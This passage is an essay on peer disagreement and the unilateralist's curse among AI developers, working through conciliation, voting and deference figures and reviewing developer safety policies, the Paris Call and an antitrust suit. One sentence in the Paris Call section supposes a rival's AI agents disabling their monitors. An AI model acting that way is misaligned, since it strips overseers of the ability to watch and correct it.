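In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) had two people view a pair of brief images and each decide which one contained a pattern that stood out. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better member did alone, but pairs whose members had very unequal ability did worse.

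The researchers explained this by supposing that the partners tell each other how confident they are and follow whoever is surer. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each can tell the images apart, the pair's joint ability is then

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Two partners do better together than the stronger one would alone only if the weaker partner has more than about 41% of the stronger one's ability. Partners with abilities of 1 and 0.8 reach 1.27 together, but partners with abilities of 1 and 0.3 reach only 0.92, so the stronger partner would do better to ignore the weaker one.

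*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) found that pairs in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight regardless of ability. The weaker partner gave the stronger one's opinions too little weight, and the stronger partner gave the weaker one's too much. This equality bias persisted when the researchers told partners how much their abilities differed and when they paid them for joint accuracy.

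AI developers could make more mistakes if they treat a less accurate developer as a peer. Suppose one developer answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about safeguards correctly and another answers 60% correctly, their errors are independent, and they flip a coin whenever they disagree. They will both be right on 54% of questions and disagree on 42%, so their joint answer will be right 75% of the time. If they always followed the more accurate developer, they would be right 90% of the time.

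The experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the self-ranking studies and in the pairs, people behaved as if they were closer to equal in ability than they were. Weak judges who do this overrate themselves, and strong judges underrate themselves. The advice studies also found that people generally prefer their own opinions, so they give even a peer's opinion too little weight. This preference may be weaker when two people must agree on an answer in person, because each can hear the other's reasons and may not want to seem arrogant. Yaniv's finding that knowledgeable people discount advice more is also compatible with the equality bias, because stronger judges should discount advice more and can do so but still discount it too little.

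### From students to companies

None of these experiments involved a company, let alone an AI developer. The results probably have some bearing on executives, since a few people usually make a company's most important judgments and they are open to the same errors as anyone else. Kruger and Dunning cite older research in which business managers rated themselves above the typical manager. Like participants in advice experiments, executives also know their own reasons far better than their rivals'.

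But companies can correct errors that individuals cannot. They can hire outsiders, keep records of forecasts and ask two teams to answer the same question separately. They can also make errors worse by promoting the most confident people. Frontier developers are also a selected group. Even the least capable one employs skilled engineers, whereas the bottom quarter of a class may not know basic grammar. The results for the worst students are therefore a poor guide to how badly such a company would misjudge itself. Its engineers' expertise could even lead it into epistemic trespassing, which means judging questions outside one's own field.

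The equality bias seems less likely to affect two rivals that communicate mainly through press releases, and commercial interest gives each a further reason to favour its own judgement. The bias could be stronger inside a company, where a safety team might defer out of politeness to a product team that knows much less about the risk. It could also arise in an industry body that gives every member one vote.

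A developer can't use these findings to work out an exact correction to its estimate of its own accuracy. Subtracting ten percentage points might fix a weak company's overconfidence, but it would make a strong company defer even more. A better response is to put less trust in any self-ranking that nobody has checked.

### When both developers rank themselves first

Suppose two developers disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Each thinks it has an accuracy of 0.8 on such questions and its rival only 0.6. By the two-party formula, each should be 73% confident that it is right, although only one of them can be. They also disagree about the ranking. If they should conciliate about the danger, it seems they should conciliate about the ranking too. A developer that gives each ranking a 50% chance of being correct should be only

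0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.5

confident about the danger.

The developer may reply that it is also the better judge of rankings, so it need not give its rival's ranking equal weight. But the rival can say the same, and then they disagree about who judges rankings better. Each new claim to be the better judge leads to another dispute, so the result may be an infinite regress.

The regress does less damage than one might expect. Suppose the better judge in every dispute has an accuracy of 0.8 and the other 0.6. The developer has to stop the regress at some point and assume that it is the better judge.

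| What the developer assumes it judges better than its rival | Confidence that it is right about the danger |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is dangerous | 73% |
| Who judges danger better | 60% |
| Who judges rankings of that kind better | 55% |
| Who is better at settling that last dispute | 52% |

At each step, the distance from 50% shrinks to 5/11 of what it was. A developer that keeps falling back on a higher claim of superiority gains less each time, and one that never reaches an undisputed claim ends up at 50%.

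A defender of the steadfast view would object to the first step, since a developer with a well-founded ranking may not have to give it up just because a rival rejects it. Conciliation also faces a difficulty, because the developer has to set aside more of its own reasoning at each level and may end up with too little left to judge anyone, like Ann when she assesses Beth's views on abortion. It is then not obvious that 50% is the correct answer rather than just a convenient one.

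Evidence that both sides accept can stop the regress at any step. If scored forecasts showed that the developer's ranking had an 80% chance of being correct, the developer could be 64% confident about the danger without claiming any special talent for ranking people. So two developers that each rank themselves first would do better to agree on a set of forecasts to score than to argue about which of them is wiser.

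### Demoting a rival because it disagrees

Gregory Lewis, who defends a strong form of conciliation called *epistemic modesty*, thinks it is a mistake to conclude that someone is not your peer because you think they got this question wrong. If an apparent peer rejects arguments that you find convincing, he thinks you should lose confidence in the arguments before you lose confidence in the peer. He asks how well people generally do when they demote those who disagree with them. A crank who believes that there are no more real numbers than whole numbers could use the same method to conclude that all mathematicians are fools. Lewis accepts that experts are sometimes badly wrong, but thinks that groups who reject the experts have an even worse record. On AI, he would move his view towards that of sceptical researchers in proportion to their expertise, even if their arguments did not persuade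 him.

One critic asked Lewis about a case where someone as intelligent as you denies an obvious truth, such as that if something is so, then it is so. The critic argued that you would surely trust them less on the next question, and asked why you shouldn't also trust them less on this one. Lewis answered that almost everyone else agrees with you about obvious truths, so you are relying on their opinions as well as your own.

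A small calculation shows why both of them have a point. The earlier rival of unknown standing is equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.6. When it merely disagreed with a developer whose own accuracy was 0.75, the chance that it was the stronger judge fell from 0.5 to 0.4. If it instead gives the wrong answer to a question whose answer is certain, that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because the weaker judge makes four times as many mistakes. A wrong answer should therefore count more against whoever gives it when the right answer is more certain on independent grounds. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is very far from certain on such grounds.

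The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known critics of modesty. He recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, later known for his own AI forecasts, asking him why he did not move his own forecast towards those of all the smart people who expected powerful AI much later. Yudkowsky replied that he did not consider them his epistemic peers. He believed he had already taken their arguments into account, while they had not understood his. He thinks people find such a reply offensive because they confuse being a good judge of a question with being intelligent or having high status, though someone brilliant and widely respected can still reason badly about when powerful AI will arrive.

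Many forecasters, including Aschenbrenner, now expect powerful AI much sooner than they once did, which is some evidence that Yudkowsky judged that question better than the people he declined to follow. It is weaker evidence for a general policy of trusting your own judgment, because people who did so and were wrong seldom talk about it. He is clearly right that being respected is different from being accurate. A large valuation or a famous founder does not make a company a good judge of danger, and a developer that moved its views towards a rival's for such reasons would be deferring to status.

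Lewis and Yudkowsky differ most over whether you can use your own assessment of someone's arguments to decide how far to trust them. Christensen's version of Independence forbids this when the arguments concern the disputed claim. Applied strictly, that rule seems too severe for AI developers. Suppose a developer finds that a rival's safety report counts the same 500 tests twice. The developer noticed the error while thinking about the disputed question, but it could show the error to someone with no opinion about the danger, and the rival would probably admit it. The developer may therefore reasonably trust the report less. It would not have good reason to do so if its only complaint were that the report reaches the wrong conclusion or "underestimates" a risk whose size is in dispute.

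### Conciliating about conciliation

Two developers could both accept the equal weight view and still disagree about which of them is the better judge. They could also disagree about the equal weight view itself, which raises a different problem. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) argues that a rule requiring conciliation about everything is incoherent.

Suppose a developer that follows a conciliatory rule has a credence of 0.7 that a model is dangerous. A peer has a credence of 0.3, so the developer moves to 0.5. It then learns that philosophers it respects reject conciliation. Its rule now requires it to become less sure that conciliation is correct, which gives it a reason to move back above 0.5. But the same rule requires it to stay at 0.5 in response to its peer. Elga objects that the rule's requirements contradict each other, so no credence can satisfy them. This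 is more serious than the puzzle about Connie, whose credence at least settles at about two thirds.

Christensen once thought a philosopher could keep defending conciliation without being confident in it, much as a scientist can pursue a promising theory that most colleagues doubt, and could hope that the doubters would eventually accept it. He later decided that this view underestimated the problem, because even if everyone accepted conciliation, its instructions would still be contradictory for the possible situation in which respected people rejected it.

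Elga's solution is a *partly conciliatory* view, on which you move toward your peers' opinions on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This may look like special pleading, since defenders of conciliation would exempt their own theory from the treatment they recommend for everyone else's. Elga can answer that any method of forming beliefs runs into the same contradiction if it sometimes recommends a competing method over itself. Every complete and coherent method therefore needs such an exception, including those his opponents prefer.

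Christensen thinks the problem extends beyond disagreement. Nearly everyone accepts that you should trust your reasoning less if you have probably taken a drug that impairs it. But if the drug impairs reasoning about that principle, you have grounds to doubt the principle, and the same contradiction follows even though nobody has disagreed with you. An exception for disagreement alone would therefore not remove the contradiction. Christensen instead responds that the ideals of rational belief can conflict, so in some situations you will violate one of them whatever you do. This does not show that any of the ideals is mistaken, just as making two promises you cannot both keep does not show that promises don't matter.

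Elga's exception lets a developer that favours conciliation keep its rule, but it also lets a steadfast rival keep its own. This is a drawback for developers that hope to reach agreement, because the exception makes each method coherent without showing which is correct. Companies can avoid this problem more easily than philosophers, since they can agree on a procedure without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two developers could decide in January to average their forecasts of whether each safeguard will hold, publish the result in June, and not change the procedure until the following year. If one of them read Elga in March and began to doubt that averaging is the right way to form beliefs, it could still publish the average in June as promised.

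## Who should decide when any one developer can go ahead

Even if developers agree on how to combine their forecasts, they still have to settle who decides whether to train the next model. If any developer can go ahead alone, the least worried one in effect decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so first. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

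### Why the most optimistic estimate decides

Suppose a project has a true value V*, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N parties could carry it out alone, and each estimates its value with a random error. They all mean well, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no greater than x. A party mistakes a bad project for a good one if its error is greater than −V*, which has a chance of 1 − F(−V*). The world avoids the project only if every party avoids this mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that somebody goes ahead is therefore

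1 − F(−V*)ᴺ.

For example, suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Each party has an 84% chance of seeing that the project is bad. The chance that all five see it is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so the project goes ahead 58% of the time. It would go ahead 16% of the time with one party and 82% of the time with ten.

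Nobody in this example is reckless or biased, and the average of the five estimates is usually close to the truth. But the highest of the five is too high by 1.16 on average, which is enough to make a project worth −1 look slightly worthwhile. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the *winner's curse*. The bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win it, and so pays too much.

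The model fits AI developers imperfectly. In the model, the project has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully a developer trains an AI system and whether the developer will hold the system back when something looks wrong. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. If the prospect of revenue raised each of the five estimates by 0.5, the chance that at least one of them leads somebody to go ahead would rise from 58% to 84%.

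A joint slowdown is vulnerable in the same way. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the curse also arises when any one party can spoil a plan, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. If a slowdown is worth +1 and works only if all five developers join, well-meaning developers will spoil it 58% of the time.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity* for people in this position who care about the common good. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the curse could be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three models for doing this.

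Under *collective deliberation*, the parties share their data and reasoning and hope to agree. In the example, if the five parties averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the bad project would go ahead only 1% of the time. But sharing information takes time, and the information itself may be dangerous. The parties may also disagree even after sharing everything relevant.

Under the *meta-rationality* model, developers don't need to communicate. A sensible bidder avoids the winner's curse by estimating what the painting is probably worth if their bid is the highest, and lowering the bid accordingly. Likewise, a developer can estimate what a project is probably worth if no other developer is in favour of it. Suppose the true values of projects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so most projects are neither very good nor very bad. Bostrom and colleagues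 calculate that each of two parties should then go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four parties only if its estimate exceeds 1. With four parties, this threshold cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%. But a project worth +1 then fails to go ahead 6% of the time, which would almost never happen if each party simply acted on its own estimate.

*Moral deference* means deferring to others in what you do but not in what you believe, or "comply in action, defy in thought", as the paper puts it. Even an arbitrary rule about who decides would help. If only the tallest person may decide, a bad project goes ahead 16% of the time, because only one person can make the mistake. But nobody would accept that rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person is a poor judge. The paper suggests obeying existing laws and customs where they restrain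 lone action, and otherwise holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, you can imagine one and go ahead only if you think you would win.

| Rule for five equally good judges | A project worth −1 goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| The tallest decides | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% |

Scientists have deferred to one another like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

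### When one developer is a better judge than the rest

AI developers are not equally good judges, as the original model assumes its five parties are. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the best judge and 2 for each of the other four. The best judge will then mistake a project worth −1 for a good one 2.3% of the time, and each of the others 30.9% of the time.

| Who decides | A project worth −1 goes ahead |
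|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | 78% |
| One of the weaker developers | 31% |
| A developer chosen at random | 25% |
| A majority of the five | 10% |
| The best judge | 2% |

Most of the vote's errors occur when at least three of the four weaker developers favour the project and outvote the best judge, which happens 8.8% of the time. In another 0.8% of cases, the best judge and at least two of the others mistakenly favour it.

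If everyone knew who the best judge was, they should let that developer decide. If they might pick the wrong one, let *r* be the chance that they pick correctly. Deferring to their choice is as good as voting when

2.3*r* + 30.9(1 − *r*) = 9.7,

which gives *r* = 0.74. So the five should defer to a presumed superior only if they have more than about a 74% chance of choosing the right one. Picking at random would give them 20%. Safety grades and scored forecasts should improve on that, but it is doubtful that they reach 74%, especially since the experiments on self-ranking suggest that developers will misjudge their own place in the order.

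The case for voting is stronger when the developers are closer in ability. If the four weaker developers' errors had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, a majority vote would let the bad project through only 1.7% of the time. That is less often than the best judge would alone, so the five should vote even if they are certain who the best judge is.

They could also compromise by giving the presumed superior three votes and everyone else one. Suppose again that the weaker developers' errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the extra votes go to the right developer, the bad project goes ahead 2.6% of the time, almost as rarely as if that developer decided alone. If they go to a weaker developer, it goes ahead 21% of the time, compared with 31% if that developer decided alone. The compromise works better than an equal vote if the chance of picking the right developer is above 62%, and better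 than complete deference if that chance is below 96%.

This works only if all the developers follow the same rule. If each defers to whoever it considers the best judge, and each ranks itself first, they all act alone and the figure is 78% again. If even one of the weaker developers ignores the vote and follows its own estimate whenever that estimate favours the project, the chance that the project goes ahead rises from 10% to 33%.

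### Good projects that nobody carries out

A rule that stops bad projects may also stop good ones. For a project worth +1, the best judge wrongly rejects it 2% of the time, a weaker developer 31% and a majority 10%. These figures are the same as before because developers are as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it, so the 74% threshold also stays the same. The result changes only when any developer can act alone. Somebody will then almost certainly carry out the good project, since all five would have to wrongly reject it to stop it. Giving every developer a veto would block 78% of good projects and let almost no bad ones through.

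The calculation treats the harm of a bad project and the benefit of a good one as equal, but a catastrophe could do far more harm than a new model does good. To guard against this, the developers could require four votes out of five. A bad project would then go ahead only 1% of the time, but they would reject a good one 37% of the time. If good and bad projects were equally common, the stricter rule would be worthwhile once a bad project did more than about three times as much harm as a good one did good.

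### When the weaker developers share their mistakes

The 10% figure for a majority vote assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If they use the same tests or contractors, as AI developers often do, several of them may make the same mistake. The next table covers the case where the four weaker developers may all rely on a single analysis but are otherwise independent.

| Chance that the four share one analysis | Goes ahead if each acts alone | Goes ahead under majority vote | Accuracy needed to beat the vote by deferring |
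|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 69% | 14% | 59% |
| 50% | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| 100% | 32% | 31% | Above 0% |

Shared mistakes weaken the curse, because with fewer independent opinions there are fewer chances for somebody to be too optimistic. But they also make voting less useful. In the last row the four always vote together, so a vote gives the decision to a weaker judge, and the developers would do better with any method that had some chance of picking the best one. A group that suspects it has a common blind spot should be more willing to defer to the developer that seems best. But neither voting nor deference will expose the blind spot if the best judge shares it.

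### Useful mavericks

One objection to conformity is that many people who ignored the majority turned out to be right. Bostrom and his co-authors raise it with the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others. It argues that society already discourages lone action enough, because dissenters risk prison, lawsuits and lost promotions, and most people dislike defying their friends. On this view, a general principle of conformity would be another obstacle to progress, and people who want to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do.

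The paper replies that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than those who did harm. It also accepts that the curse could have done more good than harm in the past, if people were otherwise too timid. Suppose the five equally good judges all underestimate every project by 1 on average. A majority would then approve a project worth +1 only half the time. If each judge could act alone, somebody would carry out that project 97% of the time, and a project worth −1 only 11% of the time. Letting people act alone is clearly the better policy in a society this timid.

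Without that bias, the mavericks' case is much weaker. A majority of five equally good judges approves a project worth +1 about 97% of the time, so letting everyone act alone raises the chance of carrying it out by only 3 percentage points. For a project worth −1, it raises that chance from 3% to 58%. Acting alone is therefore better only if at least about 95% of the projects are good. The objection depends on whether AI developers, as a group, are too timid about training new models. Investors and competitors push them to go faster, so they are more likely to be too bold.

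Ellsberg is also a poor example for a company that trains a model its rivals consider dangerous. One reader of the essay pointed out that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good, whereas many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Another suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A developer that followed this advice could publish its reasons for thinking a model safe and try to persuade its rivals before training it. The principle also doesn't require an employee who discovers a danger to keep quiet because colleagues would. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that many outsiders might have wanted Ellsberg to publish if they had been given a vote too.

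### Where existing institutions already help

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of testing, because later stages exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs are supposed to pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, since society gains from the few that succeed. Countries usually negotiate before doing something with global effects, sharing information and comparing estimates as they do.

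Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where society has no such protection, and gives three examples: unlikely disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. With rare disasters, people have little data and must rely on theory, so their estimates vary more. In the basic model, raising everyone's typical error from 1 to 2 increases the chance that a bad project goes ahead from 58% to 84%. Leaded petrol caused great harm partly because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution. Armstrong says future AI combines all three problems, though he expressly excluded the AI of 2016. He also thinks large technology companies have more reason to worry about the curse than small ones, because they can bring a product to huge numbers of people before regulators react.

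His argument is a fair reply to a sceptic like Zuckerberg, who expects customers and courts to punish careless developers reliably. For ordinary faults, such as an assistant booking the wrong flight, that punishment may restrain AI companies well enough without any special principle. But customers' complaints would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, and a court cannot make a company pay more than it owns, however great the harm.

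### Who gets a vote

A vote among the developers able to train a frontier model leaves out nearly everyone the model might harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider extending the vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge. They also note that letting only capable parties vote creates a bias, since some people never acquired the means to carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A researcher who never founded a company because she thought frontier AI too dangerous to build would be excluded from a vote open to developers who thought it safe enough.

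Including competent outsiders would make the decision more accurate as well as fairer. In the earlier example of five unequal developers, two independent evaluators whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 would be worse judges than the best developer but better than the other four. If they were added, a majority of the seven would let the bad project through 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the developers alone. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind create the supervisory body they have discussed, this improvement is a good reason to give outsiders seats on it. Doing so would also partly answer Musk's worry that a few large companies would control the body.

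There is also a case for excluding some developers from the vote. The paper describes five nations deciding whether to cool the climate artificially. One of them wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four might reasonably refuse it a vote, because they are giving up some of their freedom to decide and it is not. Excluding it could also encourage others to accept the results of votes, although it would not stop that nation from acting alone.

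### How developers respond to one another now

Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back. In late November 2026 it delayed a frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models.

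Anthropic was being cautious here, but it was acting on its own judgment rather than deferring to anyone else's. A delay can make a company's model safer, but it does little to reduce the curse. If one of five equally good judges drops out, the chance that somebody carries out a bad project falls only from 58% to 50%. If the best judge in the unequal group drops out, the chance falls from 78% to 77%, because that developer was unlikely to make the mistake anyway.

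Anthropic once promised to pause development whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to stop if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports one executive's view that such commitments made no sense for Anthropic to make alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

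An appendix to the policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or greatly speed up AI progress.

| If Anthropic has strong or clear evidence that | it will |
|---|---|
| no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but Anthropic has or soon will | delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
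| every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying as needed |
| one competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second commitment comes closest to deference in action, because other companies' standards would determine how careful Anthropic must be. But a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also says that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and that it might pause in other circumstances.

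OpenAI's policy also responds to what rivals do, but by allowing fewer precautions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. According to OpenAI (2026), the framework containing the clause was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks in May 2026.

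Both companies have a reasonable worry, but clauses like OpenAI's could make the curse worse. Once the most optimistic developer releases a risky system, others may relax their own requirements, so that one company's misjudgment leads to several risky systems. The conditions OpenAI attaches would limit this if OpenAI applied them strictly, but it would judge for itself whether it had met them.

These clauses depend on what competitors release or how well they protect it, so none applies when a better-placed rival merely gives a warning. Nor could a company that thought a rival's model was dangerous use them to make the rival stop. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to say publicly where they disagree with its risk reports. Their disagreement may change Anthropic's beliefs, but the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer still approves decisions about developing and releasing models.

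### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 several governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined the list by the next day, but Google, Meta and xAI had not.

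The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits frontier developers to build mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use. The developers also promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. The shutdown commitment supports this view, because it ensures that developers can stop a model but lets them decide when to do so.

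The Call could do more to help developers share information. Signatories recognise the value of promptly telling one another about serious incidents and early signs of danger, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. A developer that learned a rival's agents had disabled their monitors could correct an overoptimistic estimate before acting on it. Sharing information in this way is collective deliberation, which worked best in the example with equal judges.

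Signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If those standards were strict, this would be real deference in action. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg warn that national laws can move the curse from developers to countries. The country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to permit it, and a developer in a country that has not signed has no new standard to meet.

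### The antitrust suit

Developers that tried to agree on a common pace could also face legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. As Huamani (2026) described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by agreeing to slow down. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

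The plaintiffs' main evidence is public: Amodei's September essay, the agreement that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed the same day, and the employees' statement from July. Four executives can agree that a slower pace would be good without promising one another to slow down, so this evidence does not prove they made a deal. But the suit may still discourage companies from discussing one.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Huamani also reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and that Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, which he feared they would use to collude and stifle competition. His fear is reasonable,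 because a body that could delay a dangerous model could also delay a cheaper competitor's safe one. Giving outside evaluators seats on the body would reduce that risk too.

The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Even if they won, their argument would leave room for the meta-rationality model, in which each developer sets itself a stricter threshold without consulting anyone. This model is less fragile than a vote. If one of four equally good judges ignored the threshold and followed its own estimate, a project worth −1 would go ahead 21% of the time, compared with 9% if all four complied and 50% if each acted on its own estimate. A developer that raised its threshold would still lose customers to any rival that did not.
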